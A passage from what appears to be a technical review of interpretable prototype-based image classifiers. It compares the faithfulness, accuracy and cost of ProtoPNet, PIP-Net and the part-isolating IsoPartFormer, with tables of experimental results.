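| TesNet | Cosine | 295 | 187 | 58 |
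| PIP-Net | Softmax | 135 | 250 | 18 |
| ProtoPool | Focal | – | – | 67 |

A listed score limits one prototype at all positions, while a pair describes a single position, so the columns are best read separately.

PIP-Net needed an average of 18 scores per bird photograph, few enough for a person to read, but the standard deviation was 38, so some photographs needed far more. Its accuracy was 82.7%, against 83.9% for ProtoPNet. Soria and colleagues attribute the small number of scores to PIP-Net's final layer, whose weights are mostly zero and never negative. Few prototypes are relevant to each class, so few facts are needed to rule the other classes out.

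The geometric methods scale badly. On the bird images, they timed out for TesNet and the Gaussian network. For ProtoPNet, the sphere method took an average of 41 minutes per image, compared with about a second for listing the highest scores.

### Evidence from outside the part

An abductive latent explanation treats the latent patches as given. But a patch at the position of a beak can contain information from elsewhere in the image, because of its receptive field in a convolutional network or attention in a transformer. A faithful pixel map would show this by spreading over the bird. The user would then know that the match depended on more than the beak, but would no longer have a part to compare with the prototype's picture.

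Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured how much prototype networks with transformer backbones depend on such information. They removed all image patches outside each explained region, passed the remaining patches through the transformer, and recorded the accuracy on the bird images. They then retrained the last layers under the same restriction.

| Network | Original | Regions isolated | Isolated and retrained |
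|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |

The middle column overstates the dependence, since a network trained only on whole images may fail on isolated regions just because they are unfamiliar. ProtoPNet and ProtoPFormer regained little accuracy after retraining, but PDiscoFormer regained most of its accuracy, so its parts contain nearly enough information by themselves.

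In a second test, Tomczyk and colleagues painted over parts of the image with its average colour. When they painted over everything except the region in question, the evidence that ProtoPNet assigned to the region changed by 49%. When they painted over only the region, 84% of its evidence remained.

Their own network, IsoPartFormer, prevents such leakage by design. It divides the object into six parts, which it learns to find without part labels, and passes each part through the transformer separately. Since some evidence lies in how parts go together, it also processes each of the 15 possible pairs in the last layers. Every class has a prototype for each part and each pair, and the class score is a sum:

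score = Σ_k s w_k (cos(f_k, P_k) − 1) + Σ_uv (s′/15) (cos(f_uv, Q_uv) − 1)

f_k is the feature vector of part k, P_k is the class's prototype for that part, and w_k is the fraction of the object that the part covers. f_uv and Q_uv are the corresponding feature vector and prototype for a pair, and s and s′ are learned constants. Each term is zero for a perfect match and negative otherwise.

To explain a prediction, the network subtracts the average term of the three closest rival classes from the predicted class's term. Suppose a wing covers 0.3 of the bird, s is 20, and the wing's cosine is 0.9 with the predicted class's prototype and averages 0.7 with the rivals' prototypes. The terms are −0.6 and −1.8, so the wing adds 1.2 to the predicted class's lead.

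The separation is not quite complete, because the outlines of the parts and the weights w_k still depend on the whole object. If hiding the tail raises the wing's share of the visible bird to 0.4, the wing's contribution rises to 1.6 even though none of its pixels have changed. Tomczyk and colleagues report that removing the other parts changes a part's evidence by 0.0%, presumably with the outlines and weights held fixed.

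With its largest backbone, IsoPartFormer reached 91.9% on the birds, 91.5% on aircraft and 93.3% on cars. It averaged 94.3% over eleven datasets, compared with 93.7% for the best earlier prototype network. That network had a smaller backbone, though, and IsoPartFormer averaged 93.0% with one of the same size.

To test faithfulness, Tomczyk and colleagues removed parts from 200 bird images and compared the effect on each network's prediction with the contribution the network had assigned to those parts. The rank correlation was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer and at most 0.34 for the others. A separate table on the effect of each component gives 0.90 for the finished network. IsoPartFormer's high correlation is partly due to its design, since removing a part can affect only that part's own term and its five pairs. But isolation alone does not ensure a high correlation. SOP, another network that processes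 groups of patches separately, had almost no leakage but a correlation of 0.04.

In a pilot study with 33 people, participants predicted the network's decision correctly in 51.5% of trials with IsoPartFormer's explanations and in 46.5% with ProtoViT's. The sample is too small to establish an advantage for IsoPartFormer.

### Building in locality or tracing relevance

The clearest way to measure the effect of isolation is to compare IsoPartFormer with the same network under full attention. Isolation lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points on birds, aircraft and cars. IsoPartFormer also needs more computation. With the largest backbone, each patch passes once through all 40 layers and five more times through the last four, for a total of 60 layer passes instead of 40.

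Tracing relevance does not reduce accuracy or require retraining. However, the map is uncertain because several propagation rules satisfy conservation, and the positive-only rule may lose much of what distinguishes one prototype from another. In IsoPartFormer, each part's contribution follows from the score itself, so no one has to choose a propagation rule.

This favours isolation for a new classifier whose users need to know what each part contributed. They can cover a part and predict the result, which is impossible if the part's evidence also comes from elsewhere. But isolation does not show which pixels within the part mattered, or whether they mattered for colour or shape, so relevance propagation could still help inside each part.

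A new network cannot explain a classifier already in use, because its explanations describe a different model. Tracing relevance can also reveal a dependence on the background, such as the watermark in the horse photographs. IsoPartFormer crops the background away, which prevents some shortcuts but also discards legitimate evidence. Tomczyk and colleagues think this partly explains why it performs worse on general objects such as ships than the best network with full attention.

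The IsoPartFormer experiments do not include PRP or any other form of LRP, so the correlations of 0.94 and 0.34 do not show that isolation is more faithful than relevance propagation. IsoPartFormer's full-attention version, whose reported contributions had a correlation of only 0.31 with the effect of removing parts, would allow a fair test. One could propagate its class score back to the pixels, sum the relevance within each part, and see how far the correlation rises.
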